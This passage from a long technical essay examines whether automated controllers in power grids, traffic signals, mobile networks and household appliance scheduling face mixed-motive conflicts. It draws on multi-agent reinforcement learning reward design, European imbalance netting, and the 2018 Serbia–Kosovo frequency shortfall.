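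They also define a measure of alignment between an agent and its principal, which runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. In the version they use for their experiments, they subtract each party's average payoff from its payoffs and scale the resulting list to a length of one. The measure is then 1 minus half the distance between the agent's list and the principal's. It is about 0.24 for the first vehicle and 0.90 for the second, which correctly indicates that the first vehicle's objective is the one to repair.

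Capability is harder than alignment to estimate from behaviour. A bad result could mean that the controllers are incompetent or that their objectives conflict, and records of how they behave together may not be enough to tell which. Sourbut and colleagues' method needs observations of the agents acting both alone and together, and even then its estimates were less accurate for capability than for alignment. They tested it on randomly generated games, which may be easier or harder to interpret than a real grid.

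### Faithful controllers and deliberate mismatches

Fixing the controllers' objectives does not help when their owners are in conflict. Suppose the objectives of the controllers in areas A and B exactly match their owners' gains and losses, and the controllers never miscalculate. Each controller will still leave its shortfall uncorrected, and each owner will end up €2,000 worse off than if both had corrected. The loss comes from the owners' conflicting interests, which the objectives accurately reflect, rather than from a control failure.

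Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can be almost as large as the game allows. They measure the loss as a share of the gap between the payoffs when every owner gets its best possible result and the payoffs when every owner gets its worst. For A and B, the loss is a third of that gap. If each uncorrected MWh cost the neighbour €2,000 instead of €40, an owner would still save €20 by leaving its shortfall uncorrected, but the loss would be 98 percent of the gap. Better control cannot recover any of this loss, but a binding agreement or a suitable charge could.

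Even perfect control combined with perfect cooperation guarantees only that no owner could do better without another doing worse. When the two areas choose a month for repairs, their controllers might maximise a combined score, with A's part counted in cents and B's in euros. They would then choose April even if October were far better for B. Each controller would rank the months as its owner does, but A would get its preferred month because of the choice of units.

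An owner may also want its controller to have the wrong objective. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who enter figures into learning agents that then play a repeated game for them. In one example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs them 1/2 to make. If both firms enter their true costs, each agent settles on an output of 1/6 and earns its firm a profit of 1/36.

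If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The first firm's true profit rises 12.5 percent to 1/32. But the rival can also misreport its cost. When each firm enters the best figure given the other's, both declare a cost of 2/5 and earn 1/50, 28 percent less than with honest figures. An auditor who compared the agents' settings with the firms' books would find two control errors, though both firms had made them on purpose. Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which misreporting leaves both sides better off.

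Misreporting works because the agent will follow the figures it was given even when its owner would be tempted to produce less. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar effect in experiments where people delegated their decisions to autonomous agents. Delegation seemed to act as a commitment, because participants could no longer change course mid-game or react emotionally to what others did. A controller can therefore change its owner's strategic position even if it has no wishes of its own.

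### Delegated appliance scheduling

In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) use theory and simulation to examine whether delegation can make households more cooperative. They do not study installed devices.

In the introductory example, two households each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, and both prefer the same starting time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour when their total demand is at most 5 kilowatts and $10 when it is higher. Each hour an appliance is moved from its preferred time costs its household $30 in inconvenience. If both start at the preferred time, each pays $500. A household that waits one hour saves $25 on electricity but bears $30 of inconvenience, for a total cost of $505. If it waits the full ten hours, its cost is $550 and the other household's falls to $250. Together they would save $200, but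 neither household gains by being the one that waits.

This example fails the first of the inequalities that Leibo and colleagues use for social dilemmas, although Perera and colleagues call it one. If waiting counts as cooperating, two households that cooperate run their appliances together ten hours late and pay $800 each, compared with $500 each if neither waits. The general model behind the study's main results also fails the inequality. Each household's cost is 1 if both keep their preferred time and 2 + *p* if both move, where *p* is between 0 and 1 and reflects the inconvenience.

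The households can gain only by taking turns, which would lower their average cost to $400. The vehicles' scores have the same structure, since both vehicles would do better by alternating than by always sharing the autobahn. The interaction is still mixed-motive because each household would rather the other waited, while a single owner paying both bills would stagger the appliances. But the households also have to agree on whose turn it is, so the study combines a conflict with a coordination problem.

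Some of the waste in the simulations may have come from poor coordination rather than conflicting interests. When each of two households had two appliances, the game had two equilibria, one of which was best for the pair. Neither household could have gained by departing from that equilibrium on its own, yet learners whose rewards depended only on their own costs tended to settle on the worse one.

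Perera and colleagues add a bonus to the controller's reward to encourage turn-taking, without changing the household's bill. The controller gets the bonus when it has accepted a higher cost than it needed to, while its own costs and other households' costs are below their recent averages. In the learning experiments, the bonus has 99 percent of the weight in the training signal and the actual cost has 1 percent. The controller's objective is therefore very different from its owner's bill, but pursuing it can lower the bill.

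The simulations testing this used a *p* of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.51, so a cost in the next round counts about half as much as one now. The simulated populations mostly kept to their preferred times without the bonus but learned to alternate with it, which cuts the average cost per round by 25 percent.

The owners' conflict returns when only one household adopts the bonus. Perera and colleagues find that both households then have lower costs than if neither had adopted it, but the adopter is more likely to give up its preferred time first. According to their formulas, the household that yields first lowers its discounted cost by less than 1 percent, from 1 if nobody cooperates to 0.99, while the other household's cost falls to 0.51. With a discount factor of 0.95, the order matters much less, with costs of 0.77 for the household that yields first and 0.73 for the other.

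*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in a negotiation experiment with human participants. In games where an AI delegate was available, people who negotiated without it gained an average surplus of 0.218, compared with 0.201 for those who used it. Participants chose whether to delegate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### The argument from absent motives

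The claim that controllers cannot have mixed motives rests on three premises:

1. Only something that wants one outcome more than another has a motive.
2. A controller wants nothing.
3. An interaction is mixed-motive only if whatever acts in it has motives of its own.
4. So an interaction between controllers is never mixed-motive.

The first premise is acceptable as a definition. The second is true of a governor but less clear for a system that is still learning, which can pass Kenton and colleagues' test without help from its designers. The argument fails either way, because the third premise is false. Two companies that submit sealed bids for a contract are competing, even though the bids themselves have no incentives. Similarly, two owners with separate accounts can have conflicting interests whether they operate their equipment by hand or leave it to a controller.

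The argument is partly right about where to look for motives and how to change them. A charge cannot influence a governor directly, so it works only if it reaches someone who can change the settings and has reason to. Its effect may also take a long time to appear, because a fixed rule or frozen policy can keep producing the behaviour that suited its owner under old prices long after new prices have removed the conflict.

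The argument is also strongest where one organisation owns all the controllers and bears all the costs. The controllers may still have conflicting objectives, as the two vehicles do, but the organisation can change those objectives without anyone else's agreement.

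## Several controllers under one operator

If one company owned both grid areas in the earlier example, a controller that left its shortfall uncorrected would cost the company money and make nobody else richer. The objection about system-level goals is most convincing here, because the company bears the whole financial result however many controllers it runs.

London's traffic signals come close to this arrangement. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has moved them to a new control system that will cover around 6,400 junctions and pedestrian crossings, according to UKAuthority's *Transport for London deploys new traffic signal system*. TfL's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management* lists the aims of SCOOT, the software that adjusts the signal timings: to minimise traffic delays, prioritise buses (especially late ones), give cyclists in segregated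 lanes more time when there are many of them, and lengthen the green signal at busy pedestrian crossings. TfL describes a successor, FUSION, that can replace SCOOT, which has been in service for more than 30 years.

These aims can compete because a longer green signal for pedestrians delays buses waiting at the crossing. Travellers bear most of the delay and may disagree about how TfL should divide the time. But TfL decides for the whole network, and the next junction has no separate owner who would lose from the decision.

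The French grid operator RTE has a more elaborate arrangement, described in Parisot's *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (2025). Each zonal controller covers about ten substations and follows targets from a higher layer of control. The controllers use model predictive control, in which software forecasts the effects of possible actions, carries out the best one, measures the result and recalculates. According to *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026), they are meant to let local grids take more renewable power with less new construction, at the lowest cost to the community. They do this partly by automatically cutting renewable production. RTE's *Exploitation du système électrique* (2025) gives a similar aim for system operation in general, which is to keep the system working properly while minimising the need for new infrastructure.

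A wind farm's owner would presumably prefer RTE to cut another producer's output. That is a possible conflict between producers, and it would exist even if an RTE employee gave the order instead of an automated controller. It is not a conflict between zonal controllers, because RTE is responsible for both zones.

An operator's public statements about its aims are weaker evidence of its controllers' incentives than the formula their software calculates. The operator can want less delay across a city while its engineers program each junction to shorten its own queue. Research papers are more useful than these statements because they usually include the formula.

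### How researchers write the rewards

In grid topology control, an agent changes how power lines and other equipment connect inside substations, which redirects power at almost no cost. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes the usual multi-agent version as fully cooperative, with one agent per substation and one objective shared by all. Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, instead assigned one agent to each of 20 power lines and added a manager that chooses which agent acts. All 21 agents, including the manager, shared the goal of preventing a blackout.

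Researchers often treat voltage control in the same way. An inverter, which connects solar panels to the grid, can correct the voltage at its own location but also changes the voltage elsewhere. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore gives all the inverters one reward for keeping voltages within a safe range and losing as little power as possible. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) also gives a single shared reward to agents that plan maintenance on connected parts of a railway.

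A motorway study gives a direct reason for sharing. *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) has some agents that set speed limits and others that control how quickly cars enter from the ramps. It gives them all an identical reward to prevent "self-interested local games". Apart from the averaging over time, the reward is

*R* = −*w*₁ × *CR* − *w*₂ × *J*eff − *w*₃ × *J*queue + *w*₄ × *R*smooth.

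- *CR* measures the safety risk where traffic streams merge and separate.
- *J*eff measures how inefficiently traffic moves on the main carriageway.
- *J*queue measures the queues on the entry ramps.
- *R*smooth is never positive. It penalises sudden changes in the speed limits or ramp flows, and large differences between linked speed limits.
- The four weights *w* set the importance of each term.

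A ramp agent could shorten its queue by letting too many cars onto the main carriageway, but the resulting congestion would lower its reward through *J*eff. Whether the agent gains overall depends on the engineers' weights, which are the same for every agent.

A shared reward can also be the sum of local scores. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), each of nine traffic signals receives a score for the vehicles on its incoming roads, but all nine learn from the total. If a signal raises its own score by two points but lowers a neighbour's by three, its reward falls by one.

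Other designs share only part of the reward. *CityLight* (2024) adds the average score of a signal's immediate neighbours to the signal's own score, with an adjustable weight. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) weighs the number of delayed travellers at one intersection against the number across the network. In voltage control, *PowerNet* (2020) discounts the influence of distant agents. These weights resemble the reward exchange described earlier, except that an engineer sets them without negotiation.

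In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) train four connected local grids as a team that maximises the sum of their rewards, although they designed the method for clusters with several owners. Each local grid's reward counts its own operating costs, voltage violations and disconnected customers. Training on this sum does not show whether a real owner would accept higher costs to help a neighbour.

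### How controllers with one goal can fail

Fabrizio and colleagues' experiment suggests how much information matters. Each agent saw its own power line and a summary of the surrounding grid from a neural network that all the agents shared. On ten test scenarios, the complete system kept the grid running for an average of 6,114 five-minute steps out of a possible 8,064. Without the neural network, the average fell to 785, not far above the 647 steps the grid lasted without intervention. The agents had the same goal in both versions. Removing the neural network may also have made learning harder in other ways, so missing information might not explain the whole difference.

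*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using simulated agents that manage electricity demand under a limit on total consumption. Each agent responds to a number that works like a price on grid capacity, and neighbouring agents exchange their numbers to bring them into agreement. With the exchange, the agents respected the limit and met the demand, at a cost within 0.2 percent of what a central controller achieved. Without it, the agents stayed under the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. Their training and rewards were the same in both cases, so the failure came from the missing communication. Someone who saw only the second result might have thought the agents were competing for scarce capacity.

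RTE also has reason to worry about communication faults. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun, 2026) describes how RTE staff linked simulators of the power grid, its telecontrol network and the controllers to test zonal control under such faults.

Controllers with the same goal can also interfere with each other if each has learned to act as if it were alone. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) describes batteries that learn separately to regulate voltage. A battery with no help from its neighbours learns to charge or discharge strongly because it needs to. When several such batteries operate together, they all respond to the same high or low voltage and over-correct.

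Even with good information, agents have to learn which of their actions were useful, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. As the railway study explains, an agent with a shared reward must work out both which earlier action caused a result and which agent took it. Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, give the example of a signal on a congested road. Its queue might persist because its own timing is bad, signals upstream released too many cars, or the road downstream was full. If the signal learns from the wrong explanation, it may keep a bad timing plan or overreact to a problem that began elsewhere.

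Learning from the total score gets harder as the network grows. Suppose there are 196 signals, each with a score that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and a better timing plan would raise one signal's score by 0.5. If that signal learns from its own score, the improvement is half the standard deviation. If it learns from the total and the variations are independent, the improvement is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 14, the square root of 196. The signal would then need about 196 times as many trials to detect the improvement equally well.

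A shared reward can also produce idle agents. Suppose one battery already keeps the voltage nearly steady when a second, untrained battery starts to act. The second battery's first attempts disturb the voltage and lower the reward for both. It may then learn to do nothing, because it still receives a high reward from the first battery's work, even though the two would do better together after more training. Guo and colleagues suspected something similar in their river-cleaning game when all the agents received a common reward.

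Ding and Pournaras warn that agents who cannot link their actions to rewards might take advantage of others' efforts. When the reward is fully shared, this differs from free-riding because an idle agent saves nothing for itself by letting others work, and it loses reward if its help would have improved the result. An engineer could test why an agent is idle by holding the other agents' behaviour fixed and giving it more practice with the same reward. If it started to help, its idleness was a failure of learning. The result would be harder to interpret if the agent's reward also included a private penalty for acting, such as one for wear on its own battery, because staying idle might then earn it more reward.

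*Renewable energy integration and microgrid energy trading using multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (2021) proposes rewarding each storage unit in a local grid for the difference between the grid's savings and what they would have been if that unit had stayed idle. A reward based on the unit's own savings would ignore its effect on the other units, and one based on the whole grid's savings would hide its contribution. The proposed reward is a difference reward, like the one for areas A and B under a single owner, and it gives an idle unit exactly zero.

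A badly chosen reward can hurt a controller's performance even without a second agent. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a single controller to prevent blackouts on a small simulated grid. Its best performance averaged 7,937 out of 8,064 steps with a simple reward for survival, but only 4,484 with a reward that combined several aims. The combined reward apparently made it harder for the controller to find actions that kept the grid running.

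### Local rewards on the same task

Engineers have practical reasons for rewarding each controller locally. A traffic signal can immediately count the cars in its own queue, but *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) points out that it cannot observe the average travel time across a network when it makes a decision, and that a later change in travel time is hard to trace to one signal's action.

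A junction can shorten its own queue by sending cars into another junction's. *CityLight* describes how releasing many vehicles towards a congested junction downstream can cause gridlock. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2026) uses a local reward but warns that, for the same reason, this does not guarantee any improvement across the network. *CoordLight* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by also counting the queues on a junction's outgoing roads, which are its neighbours' incoming roads.

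Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, measured the effect of sharing on a simulated grid of 196 traffic signals. Each signal saw the density and queues on its own incoming lanes and chose its next green phase every ten seconds. Its local reward was

*r* = 3.0 × speed − 1.0 × queue − 0.3 × waiting time − 1.5 × pressure,

where pressure is the difference between the traffic flowing in and out, and each term is scaled to a comparable size. Zhao and Li kept the learning method the same and changed only whose rewards counted when a signal learned from its actions. They trained each version three times.

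| Rewards each signal learned from | Total score | Average queue | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1,653 | 6.77 | 298 |
| Its own and its immediate neighbours' | 1,664 | 6.68 | 276 |
| Those of all signals up to two junctions away | 1,664 | 6.50 | 259 |
| All 196 signals' | 1,068 | 15.62 | 969 |

The signals with a fully shared reward did far worse, even though their rewards matched the operator's goal exactly. Their score barely changed during training. Zhao and Li attribute this to credit assignment, because the results of 195 other signals obscured the effect of each signal's own actions. The signals with purely local rewards did nearly as well as those that also learned from their neighbours, and the differences in waiting time between the three local versions were small compared with the variation between training runs.

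Local rewards are not always safe. Zhao and Li ran the same comparison in an abstract game where 20 agents form a ring, and one action benefits the agent that takes it but harms the next two along the ring. Agents that learned only from their own rewards settled on the harmful action, and the group's total was −159. When each agent also learned from its nearest neighbours' rewards, the total rose to +158. Sharing rewards among all the agents also worked in this game, probably because 20 agents create much less noise than 196.

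The opposite results can be explained by how much of the harm returns to the agent that caused it. None returns in the ring, but a signal's queue in the traffic simulation depended strongly on its own timing, so a signal that handled traffic badly usually lengthened its own queue too. Another of Zhao and Li's games supports this explanation. Neighbours that choose the same resource split its value, so an agent that crowds a resource also lowers its own reward, and local rewards worked about as well as shared ones. Real roads may lie anywhere between these cases. Near gridlock, the cars that one junction releases could do most of their harm elsewhere, and local rewards might then fail as they did in the ring.

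### Applications from different vendors on one mobile network

A mobile operator can own the whole network and still run control software from several companies. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, publishes specifications that let operators combine equipment and software from different vendors in the radio part of a network. Small programs called xApps run on a shared platform and adjust settings such as a cell's transmit power.

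*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) studies a common clash in which two applications request changes to the same cell's transmit power, one to improve coverage and the other to save energy. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) explains the three types of conflict the O-RAN Alliance distinguishes.

| Type | What happens | Example |
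|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications request incompatible values for the same setting | One raises a cell's transmit power and the other lowers it |
| Indirect | They change different settings that affect the same performance measure | One tilts an antenna and the other changes a handover threshold, and both move the boundary where phones switch cells |
| Implicit | They pursue different measures through different settings, but one setting has a side effect on the other's measure | One changes a cell's bandwidth and so alters the capacity that the other divides between services |

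*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) calls the official definitions of conflict types incomplete and the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand. The triage study classifies a conflict as indirect if the harmful effect follows from a recorded link between a setting and a measure, and as implicit if no such link is on record. An implicit conflict could therefore become indirect once engineers documented the link.

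In these definitions, "conflict" describes how settings and measurements affect each other, not who gains or loses money. Two applications from one vendor can have a direct conflict, and so can two programs that the operator wrote itself. A long list of O-RAN conflicts therefore would not establish that any companies had opposing interests.

The remedies also assume that one organisation is in charge. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, a system that tests applications in isolation, estimates how severely they would conflict and decides which ones may run together. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) reviews other methods, such as intercepting an application's commands, trying them on an emulated network first, or training applications as a team. An operator can block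 or overrule an application on its own network, but not on a neighbouring company's.

### Conflicting objectives and conflicting interests

If the company that owns areas A and B scores each controller only on its own area's costs, the controllers have the same payoffs as two separate owners would. Neither corrects its shortfall, and the company loses €16,000 when it could have lost €12,000.

There is a good case for calling this a mixed-motive interaction, because game theorists define a game by the players' payoffs, and these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma no matter who owns the areas. More communication would not help, since each controller would score higher by leaving its shortfall whatever the other promised. An engineer who blamed poor coordination would therefore try the wrong fix. Kim and Sycara's traffic lights, which disrupt a city by reducing local congestion, have the same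 problem.

The apple game, Gathering, also supports this side. Its agents had no owners, and one team of researchers chose both agents' rewards and could have pooled them. In that respect, the game looks more like a single operator with badly chosen local rewards than like two rival firms.

The argument against calling the controllers' conflict mixed-motive is that nobody profits from it when they have a single owner, who can fix it without anyone else's agreement. The company can start scoring its controllers on total cost tomorrow and keep the whole €4,000 it saves. Two separate owners would need a contract, a charge or an outside authority, because each can gain by leaving the other to make the correction alone.

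Changing the rewards may still be difficult. Zhao and Li's traffic results show that an operator cannot give every controller the full team reward and expect good performance. It may have to find out which controllers affect each other, share rewards only among those, then retrain and retest the controllers. But the organisation that pays for this engineering work also receives the benefit.

The second argument is stronger if "mixed-motive" refers to the parties' interests, as it does here. Local rewards can give one operator's controllers conflicting objectives, but they do not give the operator conflicting interests. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, the operator has a control failure, because its controllers' objectives do not match its own. The original objection is therefore right that a single operator removes the conflict between owners, but it goes too far in assuming that all the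 controllers will have system-level objectives. Traffic engineers often use local ones for practical reasons.

The same reasoning applies to most conflicts between xApps. Suppose lowering a cell's power overnight saves the operator €10 of electricity but costs it €25 in lost service. The operator receives the saving and bears the loss, so it should keep the power up. If the energy-saving application lowers it anyway, the operator can change the application's settings or give the coverage application priority.

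A contract could create a real conflict of interest between the operator and the energy-saving application's vendor, even if the operator owned the entire network. Suppose the operator pays the vendor 20 percent of the electricity saved and deducts nothing for lost service. Lowering the power would then earn the vendor €2 and leave the operator €17 worse off. As with the Australian frequency payments, a change in what the vendor earns would help show whether money influences its settings. The operator could still block the application at any time, but it would need the vendor's agreement, or a different vendor, to change the payment.

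## Neighbouring operators that share a network

A network operator is the organisation that runs a grid or data network within a defined area. It can reprogram its own controllers but not its neighbour's, and it keeps separate accounts. Whether neighbours' interests conflict depends on what each gains by leaving work to the other and on the rules that divide the work.

### How grid areas divide the work of holding frequency

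When a power station fails, governors and motors across the whole interconnected grid stop the fall in frequency, but they do not bring it back to its target. Some area has to raise its output to do that, and the area control error determines which one. NERC's reference document on balancing calculates it in megawatts as

*ACE* = (*NI*A − *NI*S) − 10*B*(*F*A − *F*S) − *I*ME.

- *NI*A is the actual net interchange, meaning the power flowing out of the area across all its borders. An inflow counts as negative.
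- *NI*S is the net interchange that the area scheduled in advance.
- *F*A and *F*S are the actual and scheduled frequencies in hertz.
- *B* is the frequency bias, an estimate of how many megawatts the area's generators and loads contribute by themselves when frequency moves by 0.1 hertz. By convention it is a negative number, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz.
- *I*ME corrects for known errors in the meters at the border.

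Suppose a grid has only two areas, North and South, with biases of −100 and −300. North loses a power station producing 200 megawatts. Together the areas respond with 400 megawatts for each 0.1 hertz that frequency falls, so it settles at 59.95 hertz, 0.05 below normal. North's own equipment supplies 50 of the missing megawatts, and South supplies the other 150.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
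| Interchange, actual minus scheduled | −150 | +150 |
| Frequency term, −10*B*(*F*A − *F*S) | −50 | −150 |
| Area control error | −200 | 0 |

North's error equals the whole loss, although imports from South covered only 150 megawatts of it. South's error is zero because its extra exports exactly match the amount its bias predicts. South's control system therefore leaves the extra exports in place, while North's orders 200 megawatts of new generation. As that power arrives, frequency recovers and South's contribution fades.

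This depends on South having a realistic bias. If its engineers had set the bias to zero, South's error would have been plus 150 megawatts, and its control system would have cut generation just when North needed it. A zero bias would save South some fuel, but its engineers could also have chosen it by mistake.

The formula assigns responsibility but gives North no reason to accept it. In the two-area example from earlier, an owner could know its shortfall exactly and still save €2,000 by leaving it uncorrected. NERC's binding balancing standards provide a reason to correct it, because an area that breaks them risks a penalty.

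### Opposing activation and imbalance netting

Continental Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz and divides the work in a similar way. APG's *IGCC* (2023), a notice from the Austrian grid operator, explains that primary reserves respond automatically across the whole grid, and then automatic secondary reserves return the frequency to 50 hertz. Each area activates secondary reserves for its own imbalance, which might come from a failed power station, a bad wind forecast or traders who leave their positions short, as some did in Germany in 2019.

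This arrangement can make neighbours work against each other. Swissgrid's *International Grid Control Cooperation (IGCC)* (2021), a factsheet from the Swiss operator, gives an example in which Switzerland needs 100 megawatts more and Germany needs 80 megawatts less. If each controller corrects its own area's error, as its operator designed it to, Swiss power stations raise output by 100 megawatts and German ones cut theirs by 80. Together they move 180 megawatts of reserves, although the grid as a whole was short by only 20.

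Imbalance netting removes the wasted movement. ENTSO-E's *Imbalance Netting*, a page from the association of Europe's transmission system operators, outlines the process, which runs continuously:

1. Each area's control system works out its demand for secondary reserves. This is its remaining error plus any reserves it has already activated. (If Switzerland has activated 60 of its 100 megawatts, its error has shrunk to 40, but its demand is still 100.)
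2. The areas report their demands to a shared optimisation system.
3. The system offsets opposite demands, as far as the lines between the areas have room for the resulting flow. In the example, it offsets 80 megawatts.
4. It sends each area a correction signal, which changes the input to that area's controller. The Swiss controller now has 20 megawatts to find and the German one has none.
5. Swiss power stations supply the remaining 20 megawatts, and Germany's 80 surplus megawatts flow to Switzerland. The operators settle the bill for the exchanged energy afterwards.

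The 80 megawatts crossing the border were not in any schedule, so without the correction signal, both controllers would treat the flow as an error and try to remove it.

Four operators run separate parts of Germany's grid. In 2010 they began netting through a Grid Control Cooperation, to stop activating reserves against each other. Cooperation with other countries followed in October 2011 through the International Grid Control Cooperation (IGCC), which Switzerland joined in 2012, Austria in 2014 and France in 2016. A 2017 EU regulation made a European netting platform compulsory, and ENTSO-E's members had already chosen the IGCC to become that platform. According to APG, every operator required to connect had done so by the end of March 2023.

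The savings are large. APG reports that in 2022 the members avoided about €790 million in activation costs and 11,240 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of secondary reserve energy. Austria avoided about 600 GWh of this, or 60 percent of its demand for those reserves. The February edition of ENTSO-E's *Update on Balancing Platforms* (2024) gives savings of about €620 million for 2023. For 2024, the annual savings listed in ENTSO-E's market report (2025) for Germany and 19 other operators add up to about €814 million. The figure for 2025 in ENTSO-E's *Update on Balancing Platforms* (2026) is much lower, at about €301 million.

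Many operators have joined a newer platform, PICASSO, which pools their secondary reserves so that a cheap power station in one area can meet demand in another. PICASSO also offsets opposite demands, which leaves less for the older process, so the fall does not mean that cooperation broke down. ENTSO-E expected the decline and says that separate netting will become unnecessary once all participants in the older process use PICASSO.

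| Year | Imbalance netting (€ million) | PICASSO (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 790 | started in June |
| 2023 | 620 | 134 |
| 2024 | 814 | 133 |
| 2025 | 301 | 464 |

The combined figure fell from about €947 million in 2024 to €765 million in 2025, but the total is only a rough guide because the operators calculate the two columns differently. Power prices also affect the savings. A netted megawatt-hour was worth about €70 in 2022, during the energy crisis, and about €44 in the last quarter of 2023, even though the members were netting energy faster than in 2022.

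The operators estimated all these amounts themselves. For netting, they compare the price an operator would otherwise have faced for secondary reserves with the price at which it settled the exchange. Power stations might have offered different prices if the operators had needed more reserves, so the true saving could be higher or lower.

### Was opposing activation a conflict of interest?

Although their controllers pushed the grid in opposite directions, the Swiss and German operators were not rivals, because neither gained anything from the other's correction. Each paid for reserves that a single owner of both grids would not have used, and each would have been glad to stop. The controllers had separate objectives, since each corrected only its own area's error, and neither received the information needed to detect that the errors cancelled out.

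That makes the decision to net very close to a common-interest problem, but the operators' interests conflict over the price of the exchanged energy. Suppose the Swiss operator would have to pay its power stations €100 for each extra megawatt-hour, while German power stations would pay their operator €20 for each megawatt-hour they cut, since they would save fuel. Netting one megawatt-hour saves the Swiss operator €100 and costs the German operator the €20 payment, for a joint gain of €80. If the Swiss operator pays €60 for the energy, each gains €40. At €90, the Swiss operator gains €10 and the German operator €70. Any price between €20 and €100 leaves both better off than not netting, but within that range, changing the price only moves money from one operator to the other.

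So netting has a mixed-motive part, like the earlier dispute over which month to repair a line, but that part was evidently small enough for the operators to settle. All 20 entries in ENTSO-E's list for 2024 are positive, though they range from €9.9 million to €224.7 million. Membership alone would be weaker evidence, because EU law now requires many operators to join. Switzerland's membership is more informative, because the country is outside the EU and joined five years before the regulation. Swissgrid valued its own avoided activations at only €4 million to €5 million a year in 2021, and that was apparently enough for it to stay.

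Netting can still create problems for operators who are not part of a particular exchange. Power spreads over every available path, so some of a flow between two areas may load a third area's lines. ENTSO-E says that any affected operator, even one outside the cooperation, can ask for a member's participation to be temporarily reduced or suspended. The operator has to give its reasons, the duration and the limits it needs. Such a rule addresses harm to third parties by giving them a way to object.

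PICASSO has faced more difficulties, probably because sharing reserves is more likely than cancelling opposite demands to leave some participants worse off. When a neighbour buys an area's cheap reserves, local power stations earn more but local customers may pay more. In ENTSO-E's breakdown for 2024, results for producers and consumers in particular areas range from a gain of about €210 million to a loss of about €180 million. Some operators that were technically ready to join delayed because of high prices on the platform. Italy's operator, Terna, connected in July 2022 and suspended its participation on 15 March 2024, according to ENTSO-E's *Update on Balancing Platforms* (June 2024).

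After frequent price incidents, the EU's energy regulator approved changes that include letting an operator set a price above which it will leave some of its demand unmet. Italy's operator, Terna, reconnected in 2025. Switzerland's operator, by contrast, wants to join PICASSO and is ready to, and has gone to the EU's Court of Justice over whether it may. The optimisation software was working throughout both cases. The operators disagreed about the terms on which they would let it act for them, so neither case involves a controller that failed to coordinate.

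### The missing 113 gigawatt-hours

In early 2018, two operators left a shortfall for everyone else on the continental European grid. On 6 March, ENTSO-E announced that the grid's frequency had been too low on average since mid-January. It traced the deviation to the control block formed by Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro, specifically to Kosovo and Serbia. The missing energy had reached 113 GWh, and ENTSO-E said that nothing similar had ever happened on the grid.

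The shortfall was small at any moment. The 113 GWh averaged 94 megawatts over about 50 days, on a grid that stretches from Spain to Türkiye. Average frequency was 49.996 hertz, far from the 47.5 hertz at which generators and other equipment would disconnect. But some electric clocks keep time by counting the grid's cycles. At that frequency, such a clock loses 0.004 seconds every 50 seconds, or nearly six minutes in 50 days, and clocks across the continent were running about that late.

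The area control error helps explain how a shortfall could last so long on a grid full of automatic controllers. Generators and loads across 25 countries made up the missing energy by responding automatically to low frequency. Like South in the earlier example, an area that was only helping in this way would have had an error near zero, so its control system would have had nothing to correct. Only the block where the shortfall arose had an error to correct, and nobody there corrected it.

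Balkan Green Energy News' *Serbian TSO* (2018) reports that the two operators blamed different people. The Serbian operator, EMS, said that Kosovo's operator, KOSTT, had constantly taken energy it had no contract for and had broken its duty to balance its own part of the area. KOSTT's deputy director pointed to northern Kosovo, where some 40,000 Serbs refused to pay electricity bills to the Kosovo authorities. KOSTT supplied them anyway and counted the energy as a loss.

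The Italian news agency ANSA reported in *Again delays for Europe clocks due to Serbia-Kosovo dispute* that customers in the rest of Kosovo had been covering the cost of the unpaid electricity until Kosovo's regulator ended that arrangement at the start of 2018. KOSTT said it could then no longer afford to buy enough power. A spokesperson for ENTSO-E told ANSA that EMS was responsible for balancing the whole area, including Kosovo, and had not done so.

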